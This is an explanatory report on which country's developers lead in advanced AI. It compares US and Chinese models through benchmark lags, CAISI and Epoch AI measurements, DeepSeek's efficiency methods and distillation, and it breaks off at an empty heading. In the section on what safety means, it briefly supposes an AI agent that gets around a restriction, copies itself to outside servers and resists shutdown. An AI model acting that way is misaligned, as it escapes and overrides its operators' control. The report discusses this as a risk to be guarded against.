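# Which countries' developers will lead advanced AI, and whether national leadership affects safety

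## What does it mean for a country to lead in AI?

National leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a country's developers, researchers, computing facilities or users are ahead of those of other countries. Governments care about it for economic and military reasons. Most of the debate is about which country's companies build the most capable systems. At the end of 2026 those companies are American. One claim is that developers elsewhere, above all in China and Japan, will overtake them. This raises the questions of which country will lead and whether the answer matters for safety.

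People who disagree about which country is ahead in AI are often measuring different things. Some count scientific papers, some count chips, and some look only at the best model on the market. Understanding what goes into a model makes it easier to see how these measures relate.

### How developers build an advanced model

A modern AI model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that determine how the model turns an input (a question, a picture, a file of code) into an output. There are often hundreds of billions of them, and developers set them in two stages.

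In pre-training, the model works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the right answers become a little more likely. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from an institute at Stanford University, leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens over more than 100 days. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic at six operations per parameter per token:

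training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

"Compute" means computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba as having 22 billion parameters active at a time and using about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations in training. The rule implies roughly 36 trillion tokens of training text for that model. Doubling either the parameters or the text doubles the compute needed.

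Post-training turns this predictor of text into something useful. The model learns first from examples of good answers, and then from reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and an algorithm reinforces whatever succeeded. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI development at the research organisation GovAI, cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute. Post-training took about 5% of their combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. If these estimates are right, a large stock of raw text matters less than it did. Qian argues that Chinese and American laboratories pre-train on largely the same internet data anyway, and that the gains now come from specialised data that somebody has to produce.

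Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes chips, so a company short of them has to choose between serving customers and trying out new ideas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) breaks down the largest developers' compute into research, training and inference.

Chips, data and skilled people are inputs to AI development, and money can buy all of them up to a point. It can't buy chips where export controls apply. These are government limits on selling or renting advanced chips and chip-making machines to another country. A cheaper input is the output of somebody else's model. Training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories are widely believed to owe much of their progress to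 distillation, though several of them deny it.

### Four kinds of lead

A country can lead in AI by having **the most capable general-purpose model**. Capability here means performance on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. In late November 2026, the highest-scoring public model on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, was Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had 47, Tom's Hardware reported. By Stanford HAI's (2026) measure, American and Chinese models have traded the top position several times since early 2025, but on Epoch AI's index no Chinese model has reached the top since 2023.

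The United States also leads in **compute**, and this lead is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Those figures are based on where the chips are located. Epoch AI also estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Neither figure includes the machines that Chinese companies rent in other Asian countries, so a country's developers can use more compute than the country holds.

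China leads if the measure is the amount of research produced. Stanford's current AI Index puts it ahead in the number of publications, citations and patents granted, although American institutions produced more of the year's notable models, 50 to China's 30. News coverage tends to conflate research output with model development. For example, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Castillo, 2026), lists research and citations alongside model capabilities as areas in which the United States has outpaced China, but the Index puts China ahead in both research and citations.

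The United Arab Emirates leads in the share of people who use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64 there used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of Singapore with 63.4%. The United States came 21st with 31.3%, and Japan 48th. Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised usage data from its own software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and internet access. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reproduces the estimates for the first half of 2025, which were 15.4% for China and 26.3% for the United States. The Chinese figure is shaky because the data are thin in parts of the country, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes. China has more than four times as many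 people of working age as the United States, so even 15.4% would mean more than twice as many users.

A country can rank first in AI use without building models near the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released its Falcon-180B model in September 2023, and Epoch AI scores it at 111, compared with about 126 for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Conversely, Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* cites the United States as a country whose lead in innovation and infrastructure has not brought broad use.

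Qian sorts such claims by their place in the chain. Talent, data and electricity lie upstream of a capable model; sales and everyday use lie downstream. She objects to treating an advantage at either end as proof of an advantage in the models themselves. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and commentators cite this as a reason it will win, but most of that power goes to industry and none of it can train a model without advanced chips. Upstream advantages can still matter for forecasts, because today's inputs shape later models, but each needs its own argument that accounts for bottlenecks such as chips.

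### Open weights and lag

A model's weights are its parameters. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet through an interface called an API. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the AI Index, developers released 45 through an API, and the next largest group had open weights with no restriction on use. Some developers publish weights but forbid commercial use or attach other conditions.

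Whether a company releases its model's weights affects safety. A company that runs the model itself can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this, and a user with some skill can train away the model's refusals. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the top open-weight model, so a country can lead in models that anyone can download while trailing at the frontier.

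Lag is the time between one country reaching a level of capability and another country matching it. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months. Such figures are less precise than they look, because capability jumps with each model release. For example, if country A releases a model scoring 140 in January and one scoring 150 in July, and country B releases one scoring 145 in October, there are three ways to measure B's lag. Counting from A's July model gives three months, which is too short because B has not matched that model. Counting from the January model gives nine months, which is too long because B has passed it. A straight line through A's two releases reaches 145 in April, which gives six months. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 describes these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers fitted lines.

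It is also easy to confuse the lag between countries with the lag between open and closed models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, for example, relies on a British government study of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The two lags are similar as long as China's best models have open weights, but they differ when a Chinese company keeps its strongest model closed or an American company releases a strong open-weight model.

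### Which country does a developer belong to?

Anthropic and Moonshot AI are easy to assign to a single country, but Google DeepMind is not. DeepMind began as a London company, and Google bought it in 2014. It now makes Google's Gemini models and still has its headquarters in London. Epoch AI lists DeepMind's early language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, as British, and the Gemini models as both British and American.

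The nationality assigned to a model can change a headline finding. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, the highest score belongs to Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models with two nationalities. Epoch AI's claim that every frontier model since 2023 comes from the United States therefore holds only if Google DeepMind counts as American.

Datasets use different rules to assign AI models to countries. The AI Index assigns a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so the same model can count for two countries. Yet its British total for 2025 is a single model, so most of that year's Gemini releases must be missing from that total. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses the location of the authors' main organisation, which doesn't settle how to classify models from a London laboratory inside a Californian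 company.

Staffing also makes it hard to assign a model to one country, because a good part of the work on "American" models is done by people who were educated in China or whose families come from there. According to figures Qian cites, researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Some have returned to China from the United States, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI.

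The best rule depends on the purpose. In a study of scientific talent, researchers' origin and training matter. For safety, what matters is which government could order a developer to run a test, hand over its weights or stop, and that depends on where the company, its owner and its data centres are. By that standard, Google DeepMind is subject to both the British and American governments, and the work of a Chinese-born researcher at a San Francisco company counts as American.

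### What safety means

Safety, in this debate, covers preventing people from using AI to do serious harm and keeping AI systems under human control.

Misuse is when someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. For example, a criminal might have a model find a weakness in a hospital's computer network and write a program to exploit it. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards such as training models to refuse harmful requests and using filters to scan requests.

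Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct, can happen without a criminal being involved. For example, a company might give a long programming job to an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer by itself. The agent might get around a restriction and copy itself to outside servers to continue the job, and staff might then be unable to shut it down.

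Outsiders can rarely tell how likely either is with a given model, which is the argument for requiring developers to test their models and disclose the results. A law could, for instance, require a developer to check before release whether its model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and to publish the result. Developers are becoming less open in general. The AI Index finds that the most capable models are the least transparent, and 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, which makes it harder for independent researchers to check safety claims. This is limited evidence about safety, since a developer can withhold its code and still publish thorough tests for dangerous abilities. But AI News (2026), reporting on the same survey, writes that testing for harm has also fallen further behind what models can do.

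### Why knowing the leader does not settle the safety question

Even a certain forecast that China will build the best model of 2030 would not tell us whether the world would be safer or more dangerous as a result. Answering that would require comparing how Chinese and American developers test their systems, what their governments demand of them, and how each would behave if it led.

AI from countries behind the leader can also be dangerous. A criminal doesn't need the world's best model if the second-best is good enough and free to download, and a system that escapes its operators would not stay in the country that built it.

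The size of the lead may matter as well as who holds it. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing development of the most capable systems so that safety work can keep up. In the passage that Qian quotes, he writes that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states, chiefly China. On this view, an American lead of two months is very different from one of two years, even though the US is ahead in both cases. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before slowing down became acceptable, and nobody gave her a clear answer.

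## How far behind the best American models are China's?

In 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones, according to the more careful measurements. Other published figures make the gap look far smaller or far larger. Between March and November, news reports variously put it at 2.7%, 3%, eight months and 18 points. These figures come from different tests, and much of the disagreement arises because they express the gap in different units.

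### The measurements

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, Chinese models have trailed the best American models by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The long lags date from when Chinese developers were still trying to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek came within two points of GPT-4's score in May 2024, nearly 14 months later. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model passed OpenAI's o1-mini, which was four months old.

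The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a May report, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April, about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, had released GLM-5.2 in June, six months after GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025.

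Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, which used a public ranking called LiveBench. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model came sixth, and only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

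In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 28% below the best American model's 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added benchmarks, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported a score of 51 for GLM-5.2 on an older version of the index, higher than any Chinese model's score in November, although Chinese models had not got worse in the meantime.

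### Why a small percentage can be a long time

DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 in Epoch AI's data from that month. The highest American score was 9.4 points higher, at 154.0, for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro.

- As a percentage: 9.4 ÷ 154.0 ≈ 6%.
- As time, at the American frontier's pace of 14 points a year: 9.4 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.67 years, or eight months.
- As time, by the calendar: the first American models above 144.6 were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, from 16 April 2025, seven and a half months earlier.

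The percentage is small because of where the scale's arbitrary zero point lies. Epoch AI could add 1,000 points to every score without changing anything the index measures. The lag would still be eight months, but the percentage gap would fall to 0.8%. Percentage differences between ECI scores therefore have no real meaning, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

LiveBench has a different problem. Its scores have a meaningful zero, but they can't exceed 100. DeepSeek's score of 81.1 is 3% below Anthropic's 83.4, but DeepSeek lost 14% more points than Anthropic (18.9 compared with 16.6). When every leading model does well on a test, their scores bunch near the top even if the models differ a good deal on harder work.

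A lag measured in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Models without that ability had improved by 6 points a year, and at that pace a gap of 9.4 points would be a lag of 19 months. If progress speeds up while the lag stays at seven months, the follower is falling further behind in capability.

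The two ways of estimating the lag in months can also give different answers. In April 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0, and three days later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. Dividing the gap by the usual 14 points a year gives a lag of about nine months. But an American model had first passed 151 in November 2025, only five months before Kimi K2.6, and the top American score then rose unusually fast. That rise also explains why Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January 2026 by an average of 8 points but only four months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would take about seven months.

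The commentator scaling01 calls the calendar figure the backward-looking gap, meaning how long ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. It is harder to estimate because it requires a forecast, but it is arguably closer to what people mean when they ask how much time the United States has.

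### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI borrows its method from the design of school and psychological tests. Item response theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

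p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. As capability rises above difficulty, the probability approaches 1. CAISI goes from there to a lag in months as follows:

1. It runs the models on the benchmarks, with the same limits on how much text they may process and the same software around them. The May estimate drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models.
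2. It finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results together. Within a benchmark, solving a hard task earns no more credit than solving an easy one. The difficulties matter because they let CAISI compare models that took different benchmarks.
3. It gives equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Benchmarks within a domain also count equally, so three mathematics competitions together carry as much weight as one set of abstract puzzles.
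4. It puts θ on a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)
5. It draws a trend line through the record-setting models of each country and compares when the two countries reached the same height.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the May comparison, scored 1260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 12.5 to 1, which is about a 93% chance of solving it.

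The same 460-point gap makes a bigger difference on harder tasks. GPT-5.5 would succeed nearly 60% of the time on tasks where DeepSeek's model succeeds 10% of the time, but if DeepSeek's model already succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would reach 99%, a difference hardly anyone would notice. The actual results show the same pattern. Both models scored 96% on problems from a Princeton mathematics competition, but on difficult hacking exercises GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%.

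### Two months or eight

CAISI notes that, by DeepSeek's own published test results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old. But on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Two of CAISI's benchmarks were held out, meaning that the questions were not public and developers could not have trained on them. One, ARC-AGI-2, is a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI built the other, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language.

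| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics, public) | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, held out) | 46% | 63% | no result |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 32% |

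The top three rows alone would put DeepSeek's model close to Opus 4.6, and the bottom three would put it well behind. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model that CAISI used for a price comparison (DeepSeek's was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks), shows almost the same drop from SWE-Bench Verified to PortBench in the last column. This is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek's drop comes from training on the public questions. A simpler explanation is that the public tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. If so, a developer that reports mainly those tests will look close to the frontier whether or not it trained on the questions.

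*DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes DeepSeek's technical paper as saying that V4 trails the frontier by about three to six months. The two-month figure is not DeepSeek's own claim but CAISI's reading of the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report.

Other Chinese models have also looked weaker in outside tests than in their developers' announcements. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on CAISI's own software benchmark it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work and none seriously tested mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs, Kimi K3 scored below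 a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

### Does the US government exaggerate the gap?

CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result. American officials could cite a large gap as evidence that export controls work, or a small one to argue against regulation at home. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI likely has its own political agenda, and contrasts CAISI's finding of a widening gap with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had stayed roughly constant. Private benchmarks make the result harder to verify, because outsiders cannot check the questions or rerun the test.

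CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. To check that it was running the model properly, it also reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score DeepSeek had reported. The choice of domains could still be slanted. For example, abstract reasoning makes up a fifth of the total, and DeepSeek's score there comes from a single benchmark, on which it did badly.

A better test is to compare CAISI's results with those of Epoch AI, which is outside government. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, close to GPT-5.4 mini at 149.3 and GPT-5 at 150.0. GPT-5 was the first American model to pass 149.2, eight and a half months before V4 Pro's release. For GLM-5.2, the same calculation gives a lag of seven months, compared with six in CAISI's comparison. Both lags are slightly longer on Epoch AI's index, so there is no sign that CAISI inflated the lag of the models it tested. The check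 isn't fully independent, because both organisations use a version of item response theory and some of the same public benchmarks.

The eight-month estimate is weaker when applied to a whole country instead of one model. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. But two other Chinese models from the same month, Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.6 was five months behind by the calendar. Kimi K2.6 scored less than two points above V4 Pro, well within the margin of error, but using it to measure the lag shortens the result by more than three months. Eight months was therefore a fair estimate of DeepSeek's lag in May 2026, but it probably overstated China's.

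### Was the gap closing at the end of 2026?

The gap narrowed in the first half of the year and probably widened again in the autumn. The table lists each Chinese model that set a national record on the ECI between December 2025 and mid-August 2026, with the first American model to reach the same score. The scores are from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and each lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

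| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 |
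| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.4 |

These lags are low estimates. Counting from the next American record below Kimi K3 gives 5.3 months instead of 4.4. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The American trend line passed the lower score about seven months before the model came out and the higher one about three months before. Epoch AI also revises old scores as new results arrive. Between the earlier data and the data used here, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 points to 146.5 and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1, which cut the gap between them from 9.4 points to 6.6.

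Even so, the gap is fairly clearly narrowing, and other evidence agrees. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that leading Chinese open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, as NDTV reports. On LiveBench, Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The 3% gap in October continued the decline.

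CAISI's impression in May that the gap was widening also had some basis. The gap between the two countries' best models grew from 6.6 ECI points in early December to 10.7 in late April, when GPT-5.5 Pro appeared. Kimi K3 then cut it to 5.2.

A single release can change the measured lag a great deal. On 15 July the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, whose score American models had passed seven months earlier. The next day Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and the lag dropped to under five months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the new model beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best in a test of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites. But that test covered only one skill. Kimi K3 never reached the top of the ECI, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most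 recent American models on cyber tasks.

There is less evidence for the autumn. According to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), Z.ai said in August that its GLM-5.3 had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark and closed the gap in coding. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That is longer than Kimi K3's lag in July, although it compares two individual models rather than each country's best. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and by late November models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also ranked above every Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index. In July, only two American models had scored higher than Kimi K3 on that index.

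Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could reach nine months if American companies succeed in blocking distillation, but this is a projection. LiveBench suggests a smaller gap, but it deserves less weight because it compresses differences between the top models. The evidence from late 2026 best fits a lag of six or seven months that is growing slowly. This is close to the average since 2023, so China's progress in the spring and summer may have been a normal fluctuation. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that over the past year evaluations kept showing Chinese models behind while commentators kept saying China was catching up. Both can be true if the lag shrinks for a few months and then grows again.

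### Models that outsiders cannot test

These measurements cover only models that testers can access, and developers often use a model internally for months before releasing it. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but Anthropic didn't announce it until 7 April. Epoch AI had no score for it, so scaling01 estimated a score of 161 (range 158 to 166) from Anthropic's own figures. The first model on Epoch AI's public list to reach that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. If the estimate is right and the February version was as good as the later one, the American frontier was two months ahead of what the public list showed.

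This affects the forward-looking gap but not the backward-looking lag of Kimi K3, which scored below Mythos Preview. By extending the Chinese trend line, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement, with a plausible range of about nine to 14 months. The gap would be a year if measured from the day Anthropic's staff first had the model.

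scaling01 thinks that American companies spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones, perhaps by a month, and that legal uncertainty led OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their strongest systems in the summer of 2026. If so, the American lead is larger than the public record suggests. How much larger depends on what each company is running internally, which neither government publishes. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, and much less is known about them.

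## Which Chinese developers are closest to the frontier, and how did they get there?

The Chinese companies closest to the American frontier are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. These four set all seven Chinese records on Epoch AI's index between December 2025 and August 2026, and another of them usually took the record within about two months. In April, Chris McGuire of CFR judged that the gap between Chinese companies was much narrower than the gap between China and the United States. Someone could therefore forecast that China will take the lead without predicting which company will do so.

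| Developer | Latest main model (2026) | Weights | Who pays | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Open | Private investors | Agents for coding, finance and 3D design |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash (September) | Open | Its founder and, since June, outside investors | Capable models at very low cost |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (August) | Open | Stock market investors | Coding agents |
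| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (November) | Closed | Its shopping and cloud businesses | One subscription for coding, office and cloud tools |
| ByteDance | Seed models, used in the Doubao chatbot | Mostly closed | Its advertising business | Consumer apps |
| Tencent | Hy4 (November) | Promised | Its games and the WeChat app | Agents that operate other software |

Moonshot has grown fastest. In July it sought $1 billion to $2 billion from investors and raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. By October it was worth about $50 billion and preparing to list in Hong Kong, Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports. Its annualized revenue passed $1 billion in August.

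DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside money until June 2026. It has since raised more than 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion) in two rounds, and Liang still holds about 67% of the company, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026). DeepSeek (2026) announced that its newest model, the small V4.1-Flash, had beaten its flagship, V4-Pro, in several outside tests, and since mid-September it has sent customers' V4-Pro requests to the smaller model. A larger V4.1-Pro is due but had not appeared by late November.

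Alibaba and ByteDance can spend far more than the start-ups. Alibaba said in September that it would build models with five to ten trillion parameters, compared with three trillion for Kimi K3.1 Pro. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, earns more from its AI app than any Chinese rival, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Tencent is hedging by developing its own models, selling access to DeepSeek's and Z.ai's, and buying a stake in DeepSeek.

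MiniMax, StepFun and Xiaomi are further back. MiniMax and StepFun are Shanghai start-ups, and Xiaomi makes phones and cars. All three have published the weights of strong models.

### How DeepSeek gets more out of its chips

Chinese developers caught up partly by "fast following", as Vincent Chow of the South China Morning Post calls it in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026). A follower already knows that an approach works, so it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Chinese developers still need to train large models with fewer chips, and DeepSeek's technical reports describe its methods for doing this in unusual detail.

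One method, called mixture of experts, is to use only a small part of the model at a time. Most of the parameters in a DeepSeek model sit in blocks called experts. For each token, a component called a router scores the experts and picks a few to process it. In each layer of V4.1-Flash that contains experts, the router picks six of 384, and one more expert processes every token, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model.

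V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter used per token. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 33 times as many.

A mixture of experts does not save memory, because any token might need any expert and the chips must hold them all. It also doesn't make a model as knowledgeable as a larger one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) attributes the Flash model's weaker knowledge scores to its smaller size. Search can make up for some of this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 from memory and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3, but both reached about 64 with search and other tools, according to the South Korean outlet OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

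DeepSeek has also reduced the computing resources needed to process long texts. Models use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the tokens before it. In the standard version, the thousandth token requires about a thousand comparisons and the millionth requires a million, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total work. The model also stores a record of every earlier token, called a cache, which takes up scarce memory. An agent that works on a program for hours builds up a very long text, so these demands matter more as agents improve.

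V4 reduces both computation and cache size by merging neighbouring tokens into shared cache entries. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and then use only the entries most relevant to the current token. Others merge many more tokens into each entry and use all the entries. The most recent tokens stay unmerged, since they usually matter most. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed, and 10% of the cache. The savings are much smaller for a short question, where attention doesn't account for most of the computation.

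The third saving comes from lower precision, which means storing each number with fewer bits. Developers long trained models mostly with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek trained V3, its December 2024 model, largely with eight-bit numbers, and V4 stores each parameter in its experts in four bits. Storing 1.6 trillion parameters would take 3.2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each and 0.8 terabytes at four bits. Fewer bits mean more rounding errors, so DeepSeek applies the rounding during the later stages of training, which lets the model adapt to it. Four-bit storage does not yet save time, because today's chips, DeepSeek notes, multiply a four-bit number by an eight-bit one no faster than two eight-bit numbers.

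### What the $5.6 million figure covers

These methods explain the low cost of training V3, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts at $5.576 million. That figure is 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the 2,048 chips. Many people nonetheless took it as proof that a frontier model no longer needed much money.

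The low cost was also roughly what existing theory would have predicted. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard training-cost formulas and V3's published design to estimate about 2.5 million hours of chip time, close to the reported figure. DeepSeek's model was economical, but it still followed the usual relationship between a model's size, its training text and the compute it needs. By the same rule of thumb as before, V4-Pro took about three times as much training compute as V3, despite another 16 months of efficiency work.

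Efficiency alone is therefore unlikely to put a Chinese developer in the lead. Efficient methods multiply what a company can do with its compute, and American companies can use the same methods on many more chips. DeepSeek publishes its techniques, and McGuire thinks that American laboratories are making similar advances without publishing them. To lead through efficiency, a Chinese company would need a method that its rivals could not quickly copy, or would need to keep finding new methods faster than they do.

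### How distillation works

Distillation can replace some of the expensive work that comes after pre-training. A developer that wants to copy a rival's skill at programming, for example, could do it like this:

1. It writes thousands of programming tasks and sends them to the rival's model, the "teacher".
2. It collects the answers, including any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It runs the programs and throws away those that fail.
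4. It trains its own model, the "student", to predict the remaining answers token by token.

The last step works like pre-training. If the student assigns probability p to the token the teacher wrote, its error is −ln p, which is 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.1 when p is 90%. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this error.

A developer that owns the teacher model can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry much more information than the one token it outputs. DeepSeek does this with its own models. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. Distillation is a normal engineering method, and the dispute is about using it on another developer's model without permission.

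### What the American companies and the White House allege

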